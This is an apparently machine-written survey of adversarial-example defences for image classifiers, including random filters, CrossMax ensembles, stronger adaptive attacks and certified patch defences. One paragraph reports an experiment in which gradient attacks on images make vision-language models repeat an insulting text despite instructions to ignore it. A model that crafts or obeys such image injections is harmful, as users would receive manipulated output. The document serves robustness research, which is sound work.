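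To combine the two, Guo and colleagues averaged the prediction for a quilted picture with the predictions for ten total-variation reconstructions, giving each filter half the weight. They then added cropping by averaging over ten random crops. These are some of their accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, for adversarial examples made against an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Filters | Network | Clean | Iterated FGSM | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
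|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | ResNet-50 | 70.1 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| Quilting and total variation | ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| Both, with cropping | ResNet-50 | 72.1 | 67.0 | 65.3 |
| Quilting | Inception-v4 | 73.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Against these attacks, the two extra filters added less than 1.5 points, while replacing the network added about 4. As in Wei and colleagues' tests, changing the network helped more because the attacks targeted the original one.

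Combining filters helped more in a harder test, where the attacker had access to the networks trained on filtered pictures but didn't know about the filters. Against DeepFool, an attack that moves a picture towards the nearest class boundary, accuracy was 51.5% with the three filters combined and 44.9% with the best single filter.

In a 2018 re-test, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and EOT to reduce this accuracy to zero with a root-mean-square change of only 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness steps.

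### Up to ten filters in a row

Three filters may simply have been too few. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, responded with a much larger set. Their system, BaRT, processes each picture as follows:

1. Draw up to ten filters at random from a set of 25, which includes noise, colour changes, compression, swirling and cropping.
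2. Draw a strength for each filter, such as a JPEG quality between 55 and 95.
3. Apply the filters one after another in random order.
4. Classify the result with a network trained on pictures that went through the same process.

The number of ordered sequences of k filters from a set of n is n!/(n − k)!, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains. For ten filters out of 25, that is up to 12 trillion sequences, not counting the randomly drawn filter strengths. An attacker can't check them all, and Raff and colleagues hoped that no single perturbation would remain effective against most of them.

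NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an account by members of the team, says that they could defeat every filter on its own with 100% reliability. The combination did much better. These are the ImageNet results, where top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses:

| Model | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
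|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, five filters | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, ten filters | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

With ten filters, the attacker could not make the network output a chosen wrong label on any picture. Raff and colleagues describe BaRT as up to 24 times more accurate under attack than previous work, based on accuracies of 36% and 1.5%. But the 1.5% is a weak baseline. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Kang and colleagues' later benchmark kept 38.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, though at a perturbation limit of 4/255, which may differ from the limit used to test BaRT.

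The attacks averaged gradients over 40 random draws at each step, more than any earlier test, and running them all took almost a year of computing time on one of NVIDIA's multi-processor machines. NVIDIA considers this a point in BaRT's favour, comparing it with cryptography, where a code is secure enough if breaking it would take too much computation to attempt. The analogy is weak because a defence that takes a lot of computation to attack also takes a lot to test, and someone may find a more efficient attack.

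### A sequence, a vote or a single draw

In a sequence of filters, only one has to remove the perturbation, while a majority vote among separately filtered copies requires more than half of the filters to remove it. But a sequence also accumulates the damage that each filter does to the picture.

Suppose that each of eleven filters removes a certain perturbation with probability 30% and makes the object unrecognisable with probability 3%, all independently:

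| Arrangement | Perturbation defeated | Object lost |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven filters in a row | 98.0% | 28.5% |
| Majority vote among eleven copies, one filter each | 7.8% | almost never |

The 98% is optimistic because an attacker would look for a perturbation that most of the filters leave intact. The filters damage the object whatever the attacker does, even in clean pictures.

BaRT produces each filtered picture by applying a sequence of randomly drawn filters, intended to destroy the perturbation. Because the answer can change from one draw to the next, BaRT can repeat the process with new draws and take a majority vote, the decision rule Sitawarin and colleagues attribute to it.

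Whether voting helps depends on q(x′), the probability that a random draw of filters leads to the correct label for the perturbed picture x′. If all the wrong draws give the same label, a majority vote over eleven draws is right about 75% of the time when q = 0.6 and 25% of the time when q = 0.4. As in Condorcet's theorem, more draws push these figures towards 100% and 0%. An attacker who gets q just below one half therefore still fails almost half the time against a single draw, but almost always succeeds against a large enough vote.

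A single draw has a different weakness if the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. At q = 0.9, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts is 88%. A vote over many draws would give the right answer nearly every time.

The main advantage of a single draw is that it takes less computation. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* notes that picking one classifier at random has appealed to designers with limited computing resources, but that later work found the existing methods more vulnerable than their designers had claimed. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the probabilities from 20 draws. In their tests, majority voting gave poor clean accuracy, and averaging the raw scores gave poor robustness.

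### Better gradients through the same filters

Some of BaRT's filters have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each filter and took gradients through the imitation. This is a form of BPDA. Sitawarin and colleagues tested how well it worked. They couldn't obtain the original code or networks, so they built a replica with 26 filters, ten of them per picture. They attacked it on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT at a limit of 16/255. Only the method of computing gradients varied:

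| Gradients through the filters | All 26 filters | Only the 21 differentiable filters |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Learned imitations of most filters | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Treating every filter as if it did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Accuracy fell by half when the attacker used exact gradients for the filters that had them. Even an attacker who pretended that the filters did nothing was more successful than one who used the imitations.

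Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each of an imitation's output pixels can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel picture moves some pixels much further. The imitations were also trained on unfiltered pictures, but in a sequence most of them receive a picture that other filters have already changed. Finally, the attack multiplies the gradients of all ten filters together, so one bad imitation can make the result inaccurate.

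The last column is the most informative because every filter in it is differentiable, so BPDA wasn't needed. Using it made the defence look two and a half times as robust as it did under exact gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that designers of random defences use only differentiable filters, so that others can test the defences reliably.

### How noisy gradients look like robustness

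BaRT's filters and settings might not have been the best available, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest version they could. They used an automated search to adjust each filter's probability or strength. Each trial required training a network and attacking it, and a search took about two days. For Imagenette, the final design drew 14 filters per picture from a set of 18.

They then looked for a better attack. With random filters, each gradient is an estimate from a few draws. Let H(δ) be the attacker's average loss for the perturbation δ, and h(δ; θ) the loss under one draw θ. The noise in a gradient is

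σ² = E‖∇h(δ; θ) − ∇H(δ)‖²

For a smooth, bowl-shaped optimisation problem, the remaining error after T steps shrinks roughly as

1/T + σ/√T

When the second term dominates, doubling the noise quadruples the number of steps the attack needs. Attacking a neural network is a less well-behaved problem, but the formula is a useful guide.

Diverse filters increase σ. Brightening a pixel may help the attack under one sequence of filters and hurt it under another. A short attack then fails to make progress, so accuracy stays high even if a successful perturbation exists. Such filters would look highly diverse by the gradient measures that Kariyappa and Qureshi used.

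BaRT's designers noticed that, against ten filters, each step of their attack was almost perpendicular to the one before. They took this as evidence that no single perturbation could satisfy so many different transformations, but noisy gradients would also produce nearly perpendicular steps. If each gradient consists of a part shared by all the draws plus noise, and two gradients have a cosine of 0.016, then the shared part makes up 1.6% of each gradient's squared length. If the attacker adds up 100 such gradients, the shared part makes up 62% of the sum's squared length, because the shared parts reinforce each other and the noise largely cancels.

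Sitawarin and colleagues' attack reduces the noise in several ways. It computes one loss from the average of the scores, instead of a separate loss for each draw. This loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. Within a step, the attack keeps the filters in the same order for every draw. This makes the gradient slightly wrong on average but less noisy, and this change alone lowered the accuracy under a basic EOT attack from 70.8% to 51.4%. The attack also favours gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, because these gradients agree better from draw to draw. Finally, it carries over some of the direction of earlier steps, using several running averages with different decay rates.

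The full attack needs more than a thousand steps before the accuracy levels off. With 50 steps, a version without the running averages left accuracy at 80%, and an evaluator who stopped there would have thought the defence excellent. These are the final results, with limits of 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
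|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Tuned random filters | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random filters with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

Random filters were only slightly more accurate than TRADES on clean pictures, which doesn't make up for doing far worse under attack. Training the random defence on adversarial examples helped little on Imagenette, probably because the training used only 50 attack steps per picture, which made the examples too weak for the network to learn much from them.

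AutoAttack would not have revealed the problem, since the tuned defence kept 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette against AutoAttack combined with EOT. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it, but with random filters that error may be due to chance, and the model may classify the same image correctly on the next draw of filters. Randomness also hid weaknesses in a later system that combines several image resolutions.

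### What more filters cost

Adding filters to the sequence seems an obvious response to stronger attacks. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested BaRT on CIFAR-10 with one, five and ten filters. Their attack combined EOT with the momentum iterative method, at a limit of 0.031:

| Filters per picture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
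|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 43.5% |

Sitawarin and colleagues saw the same general pattern, in which longer sequences raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Clean accuracy falls because each added filter can remove colours or texture that the network needed. The gain in robustness is less certain than this loss. A longer sequence also makes the gradients noisier, so some of the rise from 3.4% to 43.5% may reflect a less effective attack. In the black-box tests by Mahmood and colleagues, BaRT improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 25 percentage points.

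Diversity did not clearly help either. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained defences with only one group of filters, noise alone kept 8.35% accuracy on Imagenette, slightly more than the tuned mixture of 18 filters. This comparison favours noise, because the attack on it ran for only 200 steps. Defences that used only blurring, only recolouring or only edge detection kept 0%.

### Training away the protection

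Better attacks can show that a particular defence fails without explaining why similar defences should fail too. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues offered a more general explanation in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*.

Gao and colleagues first checked whether random filters force an attacker to use EOT. Athalye and colleagues had broken Guo and colleagues' defence with 1,000 steps and 30 draws per step. Gao and colleagues used one draw per step and a much smaller step size, and still succeeded on 99.0% of the pictures with a thirtieth of the gradient computations. Rotating each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction didn't stop ordinary PGD either. An attack that takes many small steps gets a new draw at each step, so it averages over the randomness even without EOT. EOT gave a clear advantage only when there was much more randomness,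 such as heavy Gaussian noise.

A designer can add more randomness, but then the network performs badly on filtered pictures and needs retraining on them. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection. Their argument concerns invariance. A classifier F is invariant to the random filters t_θ if

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every draw θ and every picture x

If this holds exactly, filtering never changes the answer, and the attacker can ignore the filters and attack F directly. The network comes closer to this condition as it gets better at classifying filtered inputs.

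They work through the argument in a toy problem. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around its label y, which is +1 or −1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. An attacker can move x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which both shifts and blurs the inputs. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Without a defence, this is

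Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. Adding θ lowers accuracy but raises this ratio. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to cancel the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the blur. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the following results. The last column is the product of the other two:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Stays correct under attack | All inputs correct under attack |
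|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column shows the trade-off that Gao and colleagues prove for this setting. Every step that restores accuracy removes some robustness, until the system is back where it started. The last column shows that the defence does not classify more inputs correctly under attack than the undefended classifier at any stage. The ratio rises only because the added randomness already causes errors on many of the inputs that an attacker could have changed.

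Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on Imagenette. They used BaRT with up to six filters and a majority vote over 500 draws, and limited the attack's perturbations to 8/255. Training on filtered pictures raised clean accuracy above 90%, but raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise at high levels, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost never succeeded before this training, but succeeded much more often after it. They stopped at six filters because of the computation training required, so the experiment doesn't cover the longest sequences.

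This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that training on filtered pictures made their filters much more effective, but the attacks differ. If the adversarial example targets another network, the defender mainly needs a network that can recognise filtered pictures, which training provides. Against an attacker who optimises through the filters, the same training makes the filters easier to ignore.

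The argument has a limit, though. Invariance to a filter doesn't by itself make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose a filter removed every allowed perturbation completely, so that t(x + δ) = t(x). An invariant classifier would then give

F(x + δ) = F(t(x + δ)) = F(t(x)) = F(x)

and would be robust even without the filter. So the argument shows that filters add nothing to a perfectly invariant classifier, but not that the classifier itself must be weak. In practice, training makes a network nearly invariant on natural pictures, which tells us little about how it treats adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest that future defences should aim for filters that change the answer only on adversarial inputs. Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defence kept 29.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network kept none, so training doesn't always remove all the protection.

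Random filters remain useful against an attacker who can make only a few queries, because each answer is noisy. That advantage shrinks if the attacker can work out the filters and simulate them. The criticism also does not apply to randomised smoothing when designers use it to prove that no small perturbation can change an answer. Apart from that use, Gao and colleagues find no evidence that random preprocessing works in the white-box setting, according to their shorter account, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* They think it is more promising to divide a task into parts that can each support an answer, such as separate frequency bands of a recording, and choose among them at random. An attacker would then have to defeat every part, and a perturbation of one part might not transfer to another.

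### Choosing among whole defences at random

Rathbun and colleagues choose at random between complete defences instead of filters. They studied BaRT, adversarially trained networks and several other designs, and found that attacks on one usually failed against another, with an average transfer rate of 21.62%. Only 0.8% of the examples made against BaRT with one filter fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer, a different type of network. Picking a new defence for each picture might therefore make it hard for an attacker to prepare.

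They treat the choice as a game. The defender picks defence d with probability p_d, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, picks an attack a. If R(d, a) is the accuracy of defence d under attack a, the defender chooses the probabilities to maximise

min over a of Σ_d p_d R(d, a)

With a finite list of defences and attacks, linear programming finds the best probabilities quickly. Suppose two defences each keep 20% accuracy against attacks on themselves and 80% against attacks on the other:

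| Defence | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Either, with equal probability | 50% | 50% | 35% |

If the attacker has only the two separate attacks, mixing the defences raises the guaranteed accuracy from 20% to 50%. An attack optimised against both defences at once lowers it to 35%. Each defence has 35% accuracy against this attack, so no choice of mixing probabilities can raise the guarantee above 35%.

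Rathbun and colleagues built such joint attacks, which add up weighted gradients from several defences and average over random draws for any defence that uses them. They also let the defender combine the chosen models by voting or flag a picture when the models disagree. They report that the best mixtures improved robustness over the single defences they tested by 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.65% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

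The solution is optimal only against the attacks in the table. A stronger joint attack adds a column and can lower the value of the game, just as exact gradients lowered BaRT's accuracy without any change to its filters. The CIFAR-10 mixtures could also include an adversarially trained ResNet that kept 52% accuracy by itself, more than BaRT did with ten filters, so the gains don't show that a mixture of weak filters would be enough.

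## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: combining image resolutions

One network can receive all the filtered copies of a picture at once, so they don't need separate branches. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presents such a system, which uses copies at several resolutions. Its reported robust accuracy without adversarial training was close to that of the best published models on CIFAR-10 and above theirs on CIFAR-100. In a related essay, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, Fort criticises adversarial training for patching failures one at a time and says the new system needs 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

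### Four resolutions and many layers

The system makes four copies of a 32×32-pixel picture. It keeps one at full resolution, shrinks the others to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4, and enlarges them again. It also adds random noise, shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare the noise and shifts to the small involuntary movements of the human eye. Stacking the copies gives 12 numbers at each pixel position instead of three. They replaced the first layer of ResNet152, a large network already trained on ImageNet, so that the network could accept this stack, and then trained it further.

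Shrinking an image works like the block-averaging filter discussed earlier. It removes most of a random pixel change, but not a change that shifts all the pixel values in a block in the same direction.

The second part of the system takes a vote among several layers inside the network. Each layer's vote is the prediction of a simple classifier trained on that layer's signals. The resolutions don't have separate votes, because every layer uses all four.

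Fort and Lakshminarayanan chose this design after finding that when they attacked an ordinary network's final output, most earlier layers still gave the right answer. The probability of the attacker's label rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on an early layer mainly affected other early layers, and the same was true of middle and late layers. But they attacked only one layer at a time. The three detectors in He et al. also shared only some of their failures when attacked separately, and one perturbation could still defeat all three.

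### CrossMax on a small table of scores

If a system averages the layers' raw scores, one extremely confident layer can outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed the CrossMax rule to prevent this. They took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The rule has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
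2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest score across the layers. The class with the largest result wins.

They use the third-highest score for layers and the median for separate networks of equal quality. The example below has three layers, the third of which an attacker has fooled, and takes the second-highest score:

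| Scores | Horse | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, raw | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2, raw | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Layer 3, raw | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| **Mean of raw scores** | 3.3 | **5.3** | −0.3 |
| Layer 1, after step 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Layer 2, after step 1 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| Layer 3, after step 1 | −11 | 0 | −12 |
| Layer 1, after step 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Layer 2, after step 2 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Layer 3, after step 2 | −11 | 0 | −9 |
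| **CrossMax result** | **0** | −2 | −4 |

The mean gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "horse". Raising the third layer's score for "dog" from 12 to 1,000 would not change the CrossMax result, because step 1 would still reduce that score to 0.

Step 2 is meant to favour classes that score consistently well across layers, but it can also favour one that scores consistently badly. Suppose three layers give their highest scores to "horse", "dog" and "frog" respectively, and each scores "cat" 5 points below its highest. The scores for "cat" become 0, 0 and 0, while the second-highest scores for "horse", "dog" and "frog" are all below 0, so "cat" wins although no layer ranked it first.

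### The reported results and the reasons to trust them

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the system with the version of AutoAttack designed for random defences, at a limit of 8/255. These are the results for ResNet152, in per cent, on between 128 and 512 pictures:

| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions, final layer only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
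| With CrossMax across layers | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Three such systems combined | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Three systems, light adversarial training | 87.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 51.3 |
| Best model then on the RobustBench ranking | | 73.7 | | 42.7 |

The accuracy figures under attack appear to come from classifying the attacked images again with fresh noise. For the three combined systems on CIFAR-100, the same paper lists an accuracy of only 37.3% at the end of the attack itself. As with BaRT, some of AutoAttack's successes may have come from a single unlucky draw of the noise.

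"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" also makes a more unusual argument for its defence, based on how its adversarial examples look. With a very loose limit of 128/255, a gradient search turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge, and a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Starting from plain grey, the search produced recognisable objects, whereas the same search against an ordinary network produced something like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

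Their own experiments give a reason to doubt this. When they built a perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, and added noise and shifts during the search, attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers also produced recognisable pictures. Those classifiers had no defence. Gradients through the four-resolution system have a similar form:

∇ₓℓ = Σᵣ Aᵣᵀ gᵣ

Here Aᵣ shrinks the picture to resolution r and enlarges it again, and gᵣ is the gradient for that copy. Three of the four terms are coarse patterns, so broad shapes may appear in the perturbation whether or not the network is robust.

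### A stronger attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with its published code and found signs that the original tests were too weak. When they plotted the loss around a picture, the surface was full of spikes. Either fixing the random noise or averaging over many draws made it much smoother, though small spikes remained.

The other sign came from a test described in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). The tester changes the network's last layer so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack being checked. A sound attack should always succeed, but the original attack on the multi-resolution system succeeded only 60% of the time. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 earlier defences had failed the same test.

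Zhang and colleagues then built up their own attack in steps. They tested it on 100 pictures from each dataset at a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack on a version that averages, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
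| Full attack, corrected in February 2025 | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The three intermediate results come from the first version of the paper, published in November 2024. Its final stage contained an error, but these earlier steps each ran PGD only once and were probably unaffected.

Running ordinary PGD for 500 steps already worked better than AutoAttack, probably because a long search averages out some of the noise. The largest drop on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, made adversarial examples against this easier version, and tested them on the real defence. Adding EOT to deal with the random noise removed another 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100.

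For the last row, they started from the transferred examples and continued the search against the real defence, including CrossMax. Even its poor gradients were useful close to a successful perturbation. They repeated this stage several times, since some attempts failed only because of an unlucky random draw, and measured the final accuracy with fresh noise. Zhang and colleagues note that others described a similar attack at about the same time. Their bibliography lists a public comment by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein questioning the original evaluation.

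### How CrossMax hid the layers' shared failures

The horse example shows how CrossMax can mislead a gradient search. The final score for "horse" is 0 because two layers rank it first, and it stays at exactly 0 when the picture changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. The final score for "dog" comes from layer 1 alone, so its gradient contains no information about layers 2 and 3. A step that moves layer 1 towards "dog" may therefore push layer 3 back towards "horse" undetected. The search direction also jumps whenever a different layer's score becomes the second-highest.

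Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this switching as a strength because the attacker's target keeps changing. It makes a successful perturbation harder to find but doesn't rule one out. If one perturbation makes all the layers prefer "dog", CrossMax returns "dog" too. An attacker may find such a perturbation by following the gradient of the layers' mean, which includes every layer at every step, and can then use it against CrossMax. Following one branch at a time also weakened Meng and colleagues' greedy attack on ATHENA.

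Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested for gradient masking by changing the rule. On CIFAR-100, a system with light adversarial training kept 57.8% accuracy under attack with a version of CrossMax that took the second-highest score, and 39.1% when they replaced the ranking in step 3 with a mean. They reasoned that this change would have lowered accuracy far more if CrossMax were masking gradients. However, the random noise in both versions also hindered the attack, so both could look more robust than they were. Transferring adversarial examples from one version to the other, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a better test.

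CrossMax also seemed to help ten ordinary ResNet18 networks with no other defence. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 22%. Some of this gain may be real, because CrossMax stops a single network from dominating. But *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that ordinary PGD was extremely effective against random ensembles of normally trained networks. When the networks shared an architecture, PGD found perturbations that fooled all of them, even without EOT.

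### Other rules that can mask gradients

A majority vote is even harder to differentiate than CrossMax, because its output changes only when a branch changes its label. The usual form of BPDA doesn't help, since a vote's output isn't close to its input. Attackers usually sum the branches' raw scores instead. One of the attacks in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* targets, at each step, the weakest model that still gives the right label.

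The same paper provides good evidence that one member can dominate a sum. Summing the scores of its three adversarially trained models gave 51.9% robust accuracy, less than the best model achieved alone. On the pictures made to fool the sum, two of the models were still right about 66% of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time and pulled the total towards the wrong class. The majority vote kept about 57% accuracy. So CrossMax addresses a real problem, and a different aggregation rule can help when the members are already robust.

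Even averaging can mask gradients if each member first converts its scores to probabilities. When the leading class is 20 points ahead of the next, the runner-up's probability is about two in a billion, and small changes to the picture hardly affect it. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) checks for this by skipping the conversion and attacking the difference

Z_t − max Z_i, over all wrong classes i

where Z_t is the raw score of the true class t. The evaluation also kept doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling, a precaution that would have helped with the multi-resolution system. Using only differentiable operations is not enough to rule out masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes severe masking in networks that are differentiable throughout.

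### The error in the critique

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported much lower accuracies, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan were due to present their defence at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. Shortly before the conference, Fort tried to reproduce the attack and found that its perturbations were too large.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains the cause. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the result of the last. If x₀ is the original picture and xₙ the picture after round n, the code should have enforced the first of these limits but enforced the second:

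- intended: ‖xₙ − x₀‖∞ ≤ 8/255
- actual: ‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The total change could therefore grow by up to 8 steps per round. When Fort ran the code, the change reached 15.8 steps after two rounds and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds, it could reach 160. The paper's first author confirmed the error by email on 10 December, and Tramèr, its senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. Comparing the final picture with the original would have revealed the problem immediately.

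With the correct limit, the attack left 13.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 instead of almost none. This is substantially higher, but still far below the original result of 47.9%.

### The accuracy that remains

The corrected figures come from only 100 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 5 to 17% on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 20% on CIFAR-100. A better attack could lower the figures further. The corrected 10.9% on CIFAR-10 is already well below the 29.91% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for their tuned random filters at the same limit.

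Zhang and colleagues tested the published version. The highest claims came from larger or adversarially trained systems, which they did not test and whose models and training code were not available. Fort ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version that reads predictions from all 54 usable layers of ResNet152. In this preliminary test, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20%, less than half of what the first paper had reported.

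Fort also questions whether all the remaining failures are errors. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked pictures, a house that the system labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Choosing from a short list, most people picked the same wrong labels as the system. If a perturbation of 8 steps can change what people see in a blurry 32-pixel picture, some successful attacks shouldn't count against the model. But two pictures and a restricted choice of answers can't show how common this is. The best model on the CIFAR-100 ranking kept 42.7% accuracy at the same limit, so ambiguous pictures can't explain most of the gap.

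### Later tests and successors

For his master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) rebuilt the system and then switched to the published code. He also tested it on another type of perturbation: semi-transparent patterns of coloured shapes like those in some "prove you are human" puzzles. In all the harder tests, combining the layers gave better accuracy than using the final layer alone. The system needed a graphics processor with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, which limited the main evaluation to CIFAR-10. Combining random noise, shuffled resolutions and light adversarial training worked best, while shuffling alone reduced robustness. Jabary concludes that robustness without adversarial training is not yet achievable.

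Later designs still look for rules that a few bad members can't dominate. *CEAR* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the input and combines several networks through the geometric median of their probabilities, which is the point m that minimises

Σᵢ ‖m − pᵢ‖

where pᵢ is network i's list of class probabilities. A minority of extreme outputs can't move this point very far. An attacker who perturbs the shared input isn't limited to a minority, though, and may fool most of the networks at once. *CEAR* also reports certified accuracy, which rests on a proof and so doesn't depend on how well an attack searches.

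Other work combines aggregation with a component that is already robust. *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Ballarin et al., 2025) combines adversarial training with a method that cleans up the input, and aggregates the results. It reports better robust accuracy than earlier defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The tests include white-box attacks designed for random defences, but AutoAttack failed to expose the weaknesses of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's system, which is a reason to test this design with further attacks built specifically for it.

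*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which Fort co-wrote, describes adversarial robustness as unsolved even on CIFAR-10. The researchers tested whether extra instructions or reasoning at inference time could make up for a lack of robustness in models that answer questions about pictures. In one experiment, they told the models to ignore any text in a picture, while PGD altered the picture to make them repeat an insult written in it. The instruction made a model with heavy adversarial training much harder to attack, raising the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference to a moderately robust model, and the attack succeeded against a model with no robustness.

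## PatchCleanser: masks with a proof that one covers the attack

Better attacks kept lowering the measured robustness of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's system. A certified defence avoids this problem, because its proof covers every attack within a stated limit. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) obtains such a proof by restricting the attacker to one small square of the picture, called an adversarial patch. The attacker can set every pixel in the square to any value. The defender knows the square's maximum size but not its location. A real attacker could print such a patch as a sticker and put it on a road sign.

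PatchCleanser masks a different part of the picture in each of several copies, so that at least one copy contains none of the patch. This meets the coverage condition. A single classifier, which can be any image classifier, then labels all the copies. A majority vote over these labels could still fail, because most of the masks leave the patch visible, so the system needs a reliable way to choose which copy's label to use.

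### Building the masks

Placing a mask at every possible position would take tens of thousands of copies. PatchCleanser instead uses masks somewhat larger than the patch and moves them in strides. If the patch is p pixels wide and the stride is s, the mask must have a width of at least

m = p + s − 1

If one mask starts at pixel 1, the next starts at pixel s + 1. A patch that extends past the end of the first mask reaches at least pixel m + 1, so it starts at pixel m − p + 2 or later. Pixel m − p + 2 is pixel s + 1, where the next mask begins.

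On a strip of six pixels with a two-pixel patch and a stride of 2, the masks are three pixels wide. They cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, with the last mask moved back one pixel to fit the strip. Every pair of neighbouring pixels lies inside at least one mask. A 6×6-pixel picture uses the same three positions in each direction, which makes nine masks of 3×3 pixels.

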